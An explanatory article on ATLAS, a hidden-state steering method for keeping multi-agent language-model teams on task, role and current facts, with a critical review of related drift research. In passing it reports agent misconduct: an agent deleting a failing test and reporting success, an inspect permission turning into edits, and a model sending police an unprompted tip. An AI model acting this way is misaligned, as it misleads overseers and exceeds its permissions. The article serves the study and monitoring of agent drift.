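# ATLAS, the University of Florida system for detecting and correcting drift in AI agents

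## What did the University of Florida announce in October 2026?

ATLAS is a method for keeping AI agents on their assigned work. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, set up to pursue a task over many steps, often with tools and a memory. Agents that work for a long time can drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses the term goal drift for an agent's movement away from its original objective over time. ATLAS reads the numbers a model computes while it writes and changes them slightly so that the agent's next message stays closer to its task, its role and the current facts.

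The University of Florida made ATLAS public in a news release of 29 October 2026, *Engineering researcher seeks to prevent AI agents from going rogue*. Sumit Jha, a professor in the university's computer science department, developed the method with his co-authors Vishal Pramanik, Maisha Maliha and Susmit Jha. On his web page, Pramanik says he is a doctoral student whom Sumit Jha has supervised since 2025. He also lists an earlier workshop paper by the same four people on "jailbreaking" language models, which means getting round their safeguards.

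ATLAS stands for Algebraic Task–role Locking with Adaptive Spectral Memory. "Locking" refers to the aim of holding an agent to its task and role. "Spectral" refers to a branch of mathematics that breaks a matrix into separate directions, each with its own weight.

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Drift No More: Spectral Locking for Long-Horizon Open-Weight Multi-Agent AI*. "Long-horizon" means work that runs over many steps. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), one of the main conferences on language technology, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting in Budapest. The university issued its release on the last day of that meeting, and the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv six days later, on 4 November. EMNLP has two tiers of accepted papers, the Main Conference and a companion publication called Findings (NaCTeM,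 2026), and the university does not say which tier the ATLAS paper is in. Pramanik and colleagues mention a supplementary release containing the full instructions for every agent, but they give no address for it.

### The doctor and the race car driver

Jha gives the example of an agent that is told at the start that it is a doctor and should treat patients. By the seventh day of work, that instruction is one of millions of things in front of the agent, and the agent loses track of it. Jha calls this "role decoherence". He thinks drift is especially likely when groups of agents coordinate over long periods, and in such groups one agent's mistake can also become the basis for another agent's work.

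Jha compares the remedy to a medical scan. An MRI of the agent at the outset looks like a doctor's brain, and a later one looks like a race car driver's. ATLAS finds the difference and calculates the smallest set of changes that would bring the doctor back. Jha says the changes have to be small because the agent is already at work. They should also come early. If an agent is 99% doctor and 1% driver, ATLAS removes the 1% without waiting for it to cause trouble.

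According to Jha, people usually manage teams of agents from the outside, through prompts, rules and systems that look up stored information. He compares ATLAS to an internal compass that keeps three questions active: what the mission is, what this agent is responsible for, and what is true right now. Each question matches a kind of failure described in the paper. In task drift, an agent departs from the current objective, as when it keeps booking flights after the client has switched to trains. In role drift, an agent departs from its assigned responsibilities and permissions, as when an agent assigned to look up records begins to edit them. In stale state ("state staleness" in the paper), an agent uses shared information that has since been replaced, such as last week's budget.

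### Inside a language model

Jha's "MRI" is a reading of numbers. A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so a 200-token message takes 200 rounds. The calculation uses the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. ATLAS does not change them, which is what the university means when it says the method needs no retraining.

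In each round, the model runs the text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers for each token, revises it, and passes it to the next layer. The list that represents a token at a given layer is called its hidden state. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, one of the larger models in the ATLAS tests, has 80 layers. In Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba on which Pramanik and colleagues ran most of their diagnostic tests, each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long. Layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the latest token's hidden state reflects much of the text before it, including the subject, the tone, and perhaps who is supposed to be speaking. The model computes its next token from the hidden state that leaves the last layer, so changing a hidden state halfway up the stack can change what the model writes.

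Such a list can be treated as an arrow. Two numbers fix an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper to a point on it, and 4,096 numbers fix an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic applies. Researchers have found that many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in it. Several directions together span a subspace, as north and east span the floor of a room. ATLAS uses a subspace of at most 60 dimensions.

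Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths. For example, the arrow (3, 4) goes three steps right and four up, and the arrow (4, 3) goes four right and three up. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows are 5 steps long, so we divide 24 by 5 × 5 to get 0.96, which means that they point in nearly the same direction. The arrow (−4, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 4) and scores 0 against it, while (6, 8), which points the same way as (3, 4) but is twice as long, scores 1. An arrow pointing the opposite way scores −1.

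The same idea extends to an arrow and a subspace, where the similarity is the length of the arrow's shadow on the subspace divided by the length of the arrow. If a 13-foot pole leans up from the floor and casts a 5-foot shadow under a light straight overhead, its similarity to the floor is 5 divided by 13, or about 0.38. A pole lying flat would have a similarity of 1.

Pramanik and colleagues use this measure to compare hidden states with anchors. An anchor is a text describing the task, the role or the current shared facts, converted into a set of directions in hidden-state space. Alignment with an anchor is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and those directions, and is unrelated to alignment with human values. In the team's pilot study, alignment averaged 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees) on turns that other AI models judged coherent and 0.43 (about 65 degrees) on turns they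 judged to have drifted.

### Agents, teams and open weights

A language model by itself only continues text. To turn it into an agent, a developer writes instructions that state the task and role, and connects the model to software that carries out its requests, such as a web search, and adds the results to the text. That text holds the agent's information about its particular job, and it keeps growing. Each message or action by an agent is a turn. In the ATLAS tests, an exchange could run to 200 turns, and all the agents in a team shared a budget of 128,000 tokens. Every 20 turns, one of the agents, the Summarizer, condensed the record to fit.

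The basic team has ten agents, all running on the same model with different instructions. A Coordinator receives every request and relays all messages between the others. A Planner splits the objective into steps, a Router sends smaller queries to the right source of information, and an Executor carries out the plan and writes the final answer. The Memory-Reader can look up facts in a shared store, but only the Memory-Writer can change them. A Critic examines plans before any agent acts on them, a Verifier checks the Executor's output, and a Monitor looks for breaches of task, role or state after every turn. A team of twelve adds one agent that is the only one allowed to call outside tools, and another that screens actions for safety and for breaches of permission.

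Pramanik and colleagues made these boundaries stricter than the work alone requires so that they could measure drift. An agent that oversteps its role often does something useful at that moment, such as answering a user's question that another agent should handle. Without a written rule, nobody could count that as a violation.

To use ATLAS, an operator must be able to read and change a model's hidden states while it runs. This is possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Customers who use a model through a company's website or programming interface usually get its text but not its hidden states. Pramanik and colleagues therefore built their text-based teams from open-weight models by Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft, Google and Mistral. They used closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges to label transcripts. A company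 that runs a closed model on its own servers can access the hidden states, so the restriction depends more on who controls the machine than on which model it runs.

### What ATLAS does from start to finish

Before a job begins, ATLAS runs descriptions of the task, each agent's role and the starting facts through the model, and records the hidden states at one layer near the middle. The main directions in these recordings become the anchors, so the first MRI in Jha's comparison corresponds more closely to a recording of the model reading these descriptions than to one of an agent at work. At each turn, ATLAS combines the task anchor, the current agent's role anchor and the state anchor into a matrix called the anchor kernel, which gives most weight to directions that the anchors share. As the model writes, ATLAS takes each token's hidden state at the chosen layer and strengthens the part that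 lies along the heavily weighted directions. The remaining layers then work from the corrected state. Changing a running model's hidden states in this way is called steering. After the turn, ATLAS updates the part of the kernel that represents shared facts. It slightly reduces the weight of older directions and adds a new one if the turn contained something that the existing directions did not cover. These steps take place within a more ordinary agent system with written role instructions, a shared memory and the Monitor, and Pramanik and colleagues use the name ATLAS for the whole system.

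### What the university claims for it

Three of the claims in the University of Florida release are definite enough to test.

1. ATLAS senses when a model begins to drift, and acts only when it needs to. Jha says that it does nothing to an agent that is still wholly a doctor. He also says that it "continually reinforces" the three questions about mission, responsibility and current facts, which sounds more like steady pressure than an occasional correction.

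2. ATLAS costs no speed or performance. The wording of this claim varies. The summary at the top of the release rules out any impact on either, while the text below it speaks once of avoiding "significant computing demands" and once of using no extra computing resources at all.

3. ATLAS helps to prevent agents from going rogue. The university presents the research against a background of recent incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model sent a police department an anonymous tip about an unsolved murder. "Going rogue" is the language of the release. In the abstract of their paper, Pramanik and colleagues write about task drift, role drift and stale state, and call ATLAS a controller for teams of open-weight agents.

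## How do AI agents lose track of their task, and does it show inside the model first?

Pramanik and colleagues describe a conversation in which three agents of a ten-agent team go wrong at turn 47 (a turn is a round in which several agents act). The Memory-Writer starts answering the user's questions, although its job is to update the shared store. The Planner relies on a budget figure that the team replaced 12 turns earlier, and the Coordinator is still sending work towards an objective that no longer applies.

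The Memory-Writer shows role drift because answering is the Executor's job, even if the Memory-Writer's answers are good. The Planner shows stale state because it uses an outdated figure, which looks right because it was once correct and is still in the record. The Coordinator shows task drift, which means departing from the current objective rather than the original one. If the user changes the instructions, an agent that keeps following the old ones has drifted.

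Drift can be hard to tell from sensible adaptation. An agent that changes its priorities because new intelligence has arrived, as its users would want, can look from outside like one that is acting on a misreading of its orders. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still have no standard criterion for goal drift.

Pramanik and colleagues suspect that the three failures all happen because the agent's hidden state moves away from the directions that represent its task, its role and the current facts. In the turn-47 conversation, alignment with the role anchor fell from 0.83 to 0.39 over five turns, and alignment with the other two anchors also fell. If they are right, a single correction inside the model could help with all three. Most other researchers have studied drift in what agents write and do, and some of the causes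 they have found have little to do with hidden states.

### How facts, rules and roles get lost

An agent with a memory will eventually hold several versions of the same fact. An old note about a budget matches a question about the budget as closely as a new note does, so a search based on similarity doesn't favor the new one. In *StaleBench* (2026) tests, memory search returned the outdated version 53% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. *STALE* (2026) covers the same fault in personal assistants, where old facts about a user continue to affect the assistant's advice.

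An agent can also fail to use the latest value after its memory system retrieves it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports 55 difficult test episodes in which the memory system gave the agent the latest value. The agent acted on it in 30 of them and ignored it in the other 25 (45%). Correcting the model's hidden states might help when the model has been given the new budget but doesn't use it. That correction cannot supply the new figure if the search returns only the old one, so retrieval failures need a different repair.

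Agents can lose rules in a similar way. Long-running agents periodically summarise their history to save space, as the ATLAS teams do every 20 turns. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that agents reliably obeyed standing rules while they could see them, but that summarising could drop those rules, because an agent writing a summary to keep the task moving treats them as unimportant.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use the term constraint drift for the wider problem of a safety rule that loses its force while agents work. By their definition a rule has force when four conditions hold:

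- it is available at the moment of action;
- it is attached to the authority under which the agent acts;
- someone or something can check it against what the action would actually do;
- it is possible to reconstruct afterwards why the action was allowed.

The examples come from a position paper and involve teams of coding agents. "Do not delete outside auth", a rule that protects every folder except auth, becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in a later summary. Permission to inspect a system turns into permission to edit it as one agent hands the job to another. An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success. These examples illustrate what can happen, but not how often it does. They also raise a difficulty for the idea that drift has a single internal cause. An agent that receives "clean up irrelevant files" and obeys may be faithfully following its instructions as it knows them.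 Its hidden state could look normal because the rule was lost before the instructions reached it.

Role drift is easiest to see when two agents talk with no person in between. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 2,500 such conversations, most of them between a customer agent and a seller agent negotiating over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Sometimes an agent, usually the customer, abandoned its own side and began to talk and decide like its partner, a behavior termed echoing. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent started talking as if it were the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's own agent accepted. Rates of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and what the agents were negotiating about.

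About 93% of the conversations ended in a completed deal, so counting only completed deals would have missed the problem. The models most prone to echoing kept doing it even when the instructions told the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Changing the reply format helped more. Echoing in the GPT and Claude models fell to 9% when every reply had to name the agent's role in a separate field before the message.

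### Does drift keep growing?

The published answers conflict. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Drift No More? Context Equilibria in Multi-Turn LLM Interactions* has nearly the same title as the ATLAS paper, found that drift levels off. At each turn, they compared a model's probabilities for possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as the standard for staying on goal. They measured the gap with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. In one setting, a model had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules of length and tone while new requests conflicted with those rules. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The gap fluctuated within a band and did not keep growing.

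To estimate where the gap settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each turn's change in the gap to the gap's current size. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the line was:

change = 29.2 − 1.432 × current gap

The change is zero when the gap is 29.2 ÷ 1.432, or about 20.4. The gap tends to shrink when it is above that level and grow when it is below. The researchers interpret the downward slope as evidence of a force that pulls the model back. But unrelated random numbers scattered around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high number is likely to be followed by a lower one. The slope for the larger Llama-3.1-70B was −1.05. The fit is therefore better evidence that drift did not grow than that anything was correcting it.

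Reminders of the goal usually helped. In the customer simulations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 cut the average gap by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. In the rewriting task, the estimated settling level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reaches the opposite conclusion about how drift grows. A stability score combining 12 measures of an agent's behaviour fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between the 300th and the 400th. But these numbers come from simulated workflows, so they show how Rath's model of agents behaves, not how a live system does.

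Observations of real models fall somewhere in between. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that echoing became more likely as a conversation went on. It began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that allowed each agent about 12 turns. Pramanik and colleagues plot the alignment of a team without ATLAS, which declines on all three anchors over a long conversation.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Dongre and colleagues measured how far off a model was at each turn, whereas Shekkizhar and colleagues checked whether an agent had abandoned its role at any point. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of a serious lapse at each turn, it doesn't get worse over time, but its chance of at least one lapse is about 10% after 10 turns and 63% after 100. In a team of agents that share a memory, one lapse can mislead the others. The tests by Dongre and colleagues also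 lasted only about 8 to 10 turns, which is too short to tell whether the level of error would stay the same in a 200-turn conversation.

It also matters whether an agent can recover after losing track of its task. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models did 39% worse on average when they received a task over several turns instead of all at once. The models guessed early at what the user wanted, relied too much on the guess, and did not recover after going wrong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that the models have the ability but misread what users mean. Their method removed much of the loss.

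*Let It Go* describes a case that is harder to correct, in which an agent settles on a false but coherent explanation of its situation. Corrections from the user often fail because the agent may interpret them using the same false premise. A reminder, which probably works well when an agent has lost track of an instruction, is probably a poor remedy for a mistaken belief.

### Do stronger models still drift?

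In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the stock-trading test that Arike and colleagues had designed. In the main version, an agent runs an investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press it to focus on emissions instead. The drift score is the fraction of the money in stocks that fit the competing goal rather than the assigned one, so an agent with 20% in those stocks scores 0.2.

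GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted under this pressure. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed little or no drift over all 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue, for 10 more steps, a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering usually named the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

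In a related test, the agent had to favour low emissions for a first phase and then switch to profit. Most models drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, models often understood the new objective well enough to put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental ones they already held.

These results depend on the setting. Most of the same models recovered well when Menon and colleagues replaced the fund with a hospital emergency queue, where the agent had fewer tools and a simpler decision. More explicit instructions also reduced the apparent drift, especially in GPT-5-mini, so some of it may have occurred because the models were unsure what the fund's managers wanted.

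For teams of agents, inherited drift is the more worrying finding. A strong model that stays on task alone may still drift by following a weaker agent's record, and a shared memory passes such records between agents. The hardest ATLAS setting carries this risk because it mixes agents from six model families.

General ability does not predict echoing very well. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5 echoed its partner in 2% to 10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64% to 73%. Two Llama models, one with only 8 billion parameters, echoed in around 10%, less often than many larger models. Reasoning before answering lowered the average rate only slightly, from 37.7% to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort did not lower it further.

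Newer models also have trouble with long tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes. Agents repeatedly failed to keep information current as the task changed, which is the same problem as stale state. Long tasks also give agents more chances to make ordinary mistakes, so drift explains only part of the decline.

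### The ATLAS pilot study

Pramanik and colleagues ran their pilot on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than most of those above, so its drift rates may not generalize to the strongest models. But the pilot was meant to test whether drift that a reader can see in the text has a counterpart in the hidden states.

The ATLAS researchers generated 200 conversations among ten agents, covering joint planning, debate, information gathering and decisions that build on one another. They labelled 14,832 turns in total and describe every conversation as longer than 100 turns. If they had labelled every turn, the total would be over 20,000. They may have labelled only some of the turns, but they do not say so.

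Three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the turns. Each judge received the conversation, the active task, the agent's role and permissions, and the current shared facts. It answered yes or no for each of three kinds of drift (task, role and stale state). A turn counted as drifted if a majority of judges answered yes for any one kind. On a sample of 500 turns, the judges reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about agents that did something helpful outside their role.

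Two people with graduate-level research training then labelled 200 randomly chosen turns without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with each other on 91% of the turns. Their consensus matched the majority of the model judges on 179 of the 200 turns (89.5%, kappa 0.79), with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The labels therefore look reasonably sound, though as usual they are less reliable when the wrong agent does useful work.

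The paper does not report how many turns had drifted, but the audit figures suggest that roughly half of the audited turns may have. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the audit's 89.5% agreement gives a kappa of (0.895 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.79, which is the published value. With only two labels, chance agreement of 50% suggests that the labels were about equally common. This is a calculation from the published percentages, not a finding of Pramanik and colleagues, and it assumes that the kappa refers to a single choice between drifted and coherent. In discussing a later experiment, they call stale state and role drift the dominant failures of the pilot, but they publish no count for either.

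For every turn they also recorded the hidden state at one middle layer and computed its alignment with the three anchors.

| Average alignment with | Coherent turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|
| Task anchor | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Role anchor | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| State anchor | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| All anchors | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The difference is large and almost the same for each anchor. The failures also tended to occur together, with correlations of 0.78 between task drift and role drift, 0.74 between task drift and stale state, and 0.72 between role drift and stale state. A correlation of 1 would mean that two failures always appeared on the same turns, and 0 would mean that one was no help in predicting the other.

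Pramanik and colleagues take this as support for a common cause, which they call a hypothesis, but several other things could produce the same numbers. The same judge marked all three kinds of drift in one reading, and after spotting one glaring failure it may have been more likely to see others. The definitions also overlap. The Coordinator at turn 47 was pursuing an old objective, and because the current objective is also a shared fact, the same error can count as two kinds of drift. The three anchors also have directions in common, which ATLAS relies on, so a hidden state that moves away from a shared direction loses alignment with every anchor that contains it.

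A stricter test would have a separate judge assess each kind of drift without knowing about the other two. It would also include turns with only one fault, such as one where the agent keeps to its role and task but quotes last week's budget. If alignment with the task and role anchors also dropped on those turns, the case for a common cause would be stronger.

### Does falling alignment give an early warning?

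The University of Florida says that ATLAS detects when a model begins to drift. The most direct evidence comes from the pilot, in which Pramanik and colleagues report that 87% of failures came within two turns after overall alignment fell below 0.55. In the turn-47 conversation, if alignment with the role anchor fell at a steady rate from 0.83 at turn 42 to 0.39 at turn 47, it first dropped below 0.55 at turn 46, which might have given one turn's notice before the three agents went wrong.

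The 87% is the share of failures that had a warning. We can't tell from it how many warnings came with a failure, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate, which is the share of trouble-free turns on which the alarm goes off. A hypothetical example shows why judging a detector requires both the share of failures it catches and its false-alarm rate. Two detectors monitor the same record of 10,000 turns with 100 failures.

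| Invented example | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures within two turns after an alarm | 87 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| False alarms | 13 | 1,900 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 19% |
| Share of alarms with a failure after them | 87% | 4% |

Both detectors would catch 87% of failures. An operator could stop the team and investigate every time detector A went off. But 24 of every 25 alarms from detector B would be false, and the operator would soon learn to ignore them.

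An alarm that went off at random on half of all turns could reach the same score, if a failure counts as caught when there is an alarm on the same turn or either of the two before it. The chance of three turns in a row without an alarm is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so the random alarm would catch 87.5% of failures. Alignment is certainly a better signal, since its averages on coherent and drifted turns are far apart. But the averages do not show how many coherent turns also fall below 0.55, and without that number it is impossible to work out how much better alignment is.

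The share of drifted turns matters for the same reason. If about half of the turns had drifted, as the audit figures suggest, then many alarms would have been close to a failure regardless of what triggered them. Much depends on whether Pramanik and colleagues counted every drifted turn as a failure or only the first in a run of them. Counting only the first would be the fairer test of a warning.

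The timing is also ambiguous. Pramanik and colleagues write in one place that failures occurred within two turns "of" the drop below 0.55, and in another that they occurred within two turns "after" it. The first wording would include failures that came before the drop. Even the second might include failures on the same turn, when the agent is already writing the faulty message and it is too late to warn anyone. Separate counts for failures on the same turn, one turn later and two turns later would settle this.

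They also do not explain how they chose the 0.55 threshold. If they picked it after looking at these conversations, it may work better on them than on new ones. The usual safeguard is to choose the threshold using one set of conversations and test it on another.

Showing that drift appears inside the model first requires knowing when it appears in the conversation. A reader might notice small signs of trouble a few turns before an outright failure. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* describes a drift score for long dialogues that does not rely on a judge waiting for a clear breach. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and timing, correlates above 0.82 with human ratings, and detects drift earlier than older measures based on word overlap. Pramanik and colleagues did not run this kind of detector on their conversations, so the pilot cannot show whether the hidden states would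 have revealed drift sooner than the text did.

### Measuring drift with ATLAS's own anchors

Pramanik and colleagues built the pilot's anchors the same way as the anchors that ATLAS pushes hidden states towards, so they acknowledge that the measurement and the remedy are not independent. This does little harm to the comparison between coherent and drifted turns. The judges worked from the text and the written roles and facts, so their labels and the alignment figures come from different sources.

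Alignment is poor evidence that ATLAS works. In the pilot, ATLAS raised alignment by 0.31 compared with a team that had only written prompts, while the best of four other methods raised it by 0.06. But ATLAS pushes hidden states towards the anchors, which raises alignment whether or not the agents do better work. The other methods either leave the hidden states alone or push them in other directions, so this measure was bound to favour ATLAS.

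Pramanik and colleagues ran two control experiments. In one, they steered the model towards random directions, and in the other, they removed the anchor directions from its hidden states. Both experiments measured the team's test scores instead of its alignment. They test whether the anchor directions matter to the agents' work, but the false-alarm rate is still missing.

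## How does ATLAS push a model back toward its task?

ATLAS corrects the hidden state of every new token by multiplying it by a matrix. A hidden state of four numbers, instead of 4,096, is enough to show how this works.

### Choosing the layer

A correction must act on a layer that already represents what the text is about and has enough layers after it to use the change. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* that the last layer is a poor choice, because by then the model has already done the computation the correction is meant to influence. Pramanik and colleagues search only the middle third of each model's layers.

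Pramanik and colleagues chose among these layers with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probe uses the total to separate continuations of a conversation that stay on the task from those that leave it. They collected hidden states from 500 conversations, trained a probe for each candidate layer and kept the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

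In Qwen3-8B, the probe worked best at layer 18, with an AUROC of 0.91. This means it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of on-task and off-task continuations 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layers in the other models were layer 24 in Microsoft's Phi-4 (0.90) and layer 28 in Meta's Llama-4-Scout (0.89).

The exact layer does not seem to matter much. Moving the correction up or down by two layers in Qwen3-8B changed the team's average score by less than 0.8 points on EverMemBench, a test of memory in long group conversations. In the team that mixes six model families, using the middle layer of every model instead of the layer selected by probing lowered the score from 49.2 to 47.9. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also found that probes work about equally well across a range of layers. They fixed a layer in advance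 at 44% of the depth of three models, and the probe's AUROC there was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths.

The ATLAS probe tests only whether a text stays on the task. Pramanik and colleagues don't report a similar search for the role or the shared facts, and the best layer for those could be different.

### Turning a text into directions

Suppose an agent's role description is 50 tokens long. ATLAS runs it through the model and records the hidden state of each token at layer 18. Each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the 50 lists form the columns of a matrix X.

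The 50 arrows have a lot in common, so a few directions can account for most of what they contain. Singular value decomposition finds those directions by rewriting the matrix as X = U·S·Wᵀ. The columns of U are directions at right angles to one another, and S holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how much of the data lies along it. ATLAS squares the singular values and keeps the fewest directions whose squares add up to at least 90% of the total. If the squares were 60, 25, 8, 4 and 3, for example, the first two directions would cover 85% and the first three 93%, so ATLAS would keep three. In the tests, an anchor usually had 5 to 30 directions.

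Anchors from one model are meaningless in another, because each model has its own hidden-state space. So in the mixed team, ATLAS builds each agent's anchors in that agent's own model, and the agents influence one another only through messages and the shared store. Translating directions between models would probably weaken their effect. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred a steering direction from one model to another, it had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the second model's own direction.

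Unlike most steering methods, ATLAS uses no comparison text. The usual method, which Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, is to average the hidden states for examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average for examples without it. This cancels out anything the two sets have in common. The published steps of ATLAS include no subtraction, so an anchor may contain directions that almost any English instruction would produce. This matters because the anchor kernel gives most weight to directions that all three anchors share, and these could easily be general features of language.

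The pilot figures are consistent with this concern. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine similarity of less than 0.09 with an anchor of 30 directions (the square root of 30/4,096), but drifted turns averaged 0.43. The drifted agents may have stayed partly on task, or much of the 0.43 may be what any text would score. Measuring the alignment of unrelated texts would settle this, but Pramanik and colleagues do not report doing so.

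### Combining the anchors

The anchor kernel K is a weighted sum of the three anchors of the agent that is about to write:

K = wT·UT·UTᵀ + wR·UR·URᵀ + wS·VS·ΣS·VSᵀ

UT holds the directions of the task anchor, and UR holds those of the agent's role anchor. Multiplying a hidden state by UT·UTᵀ projects it onto the task subspace. VS holds the directions of the state anchor, and ΣS holds the importance of each one, which ATLAS adjusts after every turn as the facts change. The three weights wT, wR and wS add up to 1. Pramanik and colleagues use one third for wS in one calculation, which suggests equal weights, but they do not list wT or wR.

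This addition gives shared directions their extra weight. If the three anchors are weighted equally and every state direction has an importance of 1, a direction in only one anchor has a weight of 1/3 in K, a direction in two has 2/3, and a direction in all three has 1. Directions outside every anchor have a weight of 0, and partial overlaps fall in between. These weights are called eigenvalues, and their directions are called eigenvectors, which K can stretch or shrink but cannot turn.

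ATLAS lets its anchors overlap, whereas many methods would first make them independent by setting them at right angles to one another. Pramanik and colleagues argue that one direction can carry several constraints at once. For example, a Planner's next step depends on the task, on what the Planner may do and on the latest facts. Setting the anchors at right angles also lowered the team's score.

ATLAS never writes out K in full, which would take 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. Instead, it places the weighted anchor directions side by side in a thin matrix F, which has at most 60 columns, so that K = F·Fᵀ. Multiplying in the other order gives the Gram matrix, G = Fᵀ·F, which has at most 60 × 60 entries. Each entry measures how much two of the anchor directions overlap.

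The small matrix can replace the large one because the two have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If z is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then

K·(F·z) = F·(Fᵀ·F·z) = F·(λ·z) = λ·(F·z)

so F·z is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. ATLAS solves the small problem and multiplies the answers by F. The work falls from about 4,096³ steps to 4,096 × 60² + 60³, a reduction of roughly 4,500 times, so steering adds very little to the running time.

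### Correcting a hidden state

The coherence score measures how strongly a hidden state h points along the heavily weighted directions of K:

C(h) = hᵀ·K·h / ‖h‖²

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. One way to calculate C is to split h into its parts along the eigenvectors, square each part, and divide by the squared length. This gives each direction a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and C is the average of the directions' weights in proportion to those shares. A state that lies entirely along directions shared by all three anchors scores 1, and a state entirely outside the anchors scores 0. C counts shared directions more heavily, unlike alignment with an anchor, which counts all of that anchor's directions equally.

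ATLAS then replaces h with

h′ = (I + a·K)·h

I is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, so the correction adds a·K·h to the original state. A part of h along a direction with weight λ becomes 1 + aλ times as large. The number a sets the strength:

a = min(α, ξ/λ1)

λ1 is the largest weight in K, and both α and ξ are 0.15 by default. Pramanik and colleagues chose α from four values between 0.05 and 0.20, using 50 conversations per model that they kept out of the tests. The second term is a cap, which stops any direction from growing by more than 15% in one correction.

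At the default settings, the cap probably never takes effect. The three weights add up to 1, so λ1 cannot exceed 1 unless some state direction has an importance above 1. New state directions start at 1 and then decline, but Pramanik and colleagues do not give the importance of the initial ones. If λ1 is at most 1, ξ/λ1 is at least 0.15, so a is always 0.15. Raising ξ to 0.20 should therefore change nothing. The reported EverMemBench scores are 54.1 at the default and 53.9 at 0.20, a smaller gap than the usual variation between runs.

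In the four-number example, the first direction belongs to all three anchors, the second only to the task anchor, the third only to the role anchor, and the fourth to none. The hidden state is (1, 1, 1, 3), so most of it lies outside the anchors.

| Direction | Weight in K | Before | Multiplied by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In all three anchors | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| In the task anchor only | 1/3 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
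| In the role anchor only | 1/3 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| In no anchor | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 3 |

The squared length of the original state is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12, so C is (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 12 = 0.139. The correction raises the squared length to 12.53 and C to 2.06 ÷ 12.53 = 0.164. It also raises alignment with the task anchor, which contains the first two directions, from 0.41 to 0.44.

### Why the coherence score cannot fall

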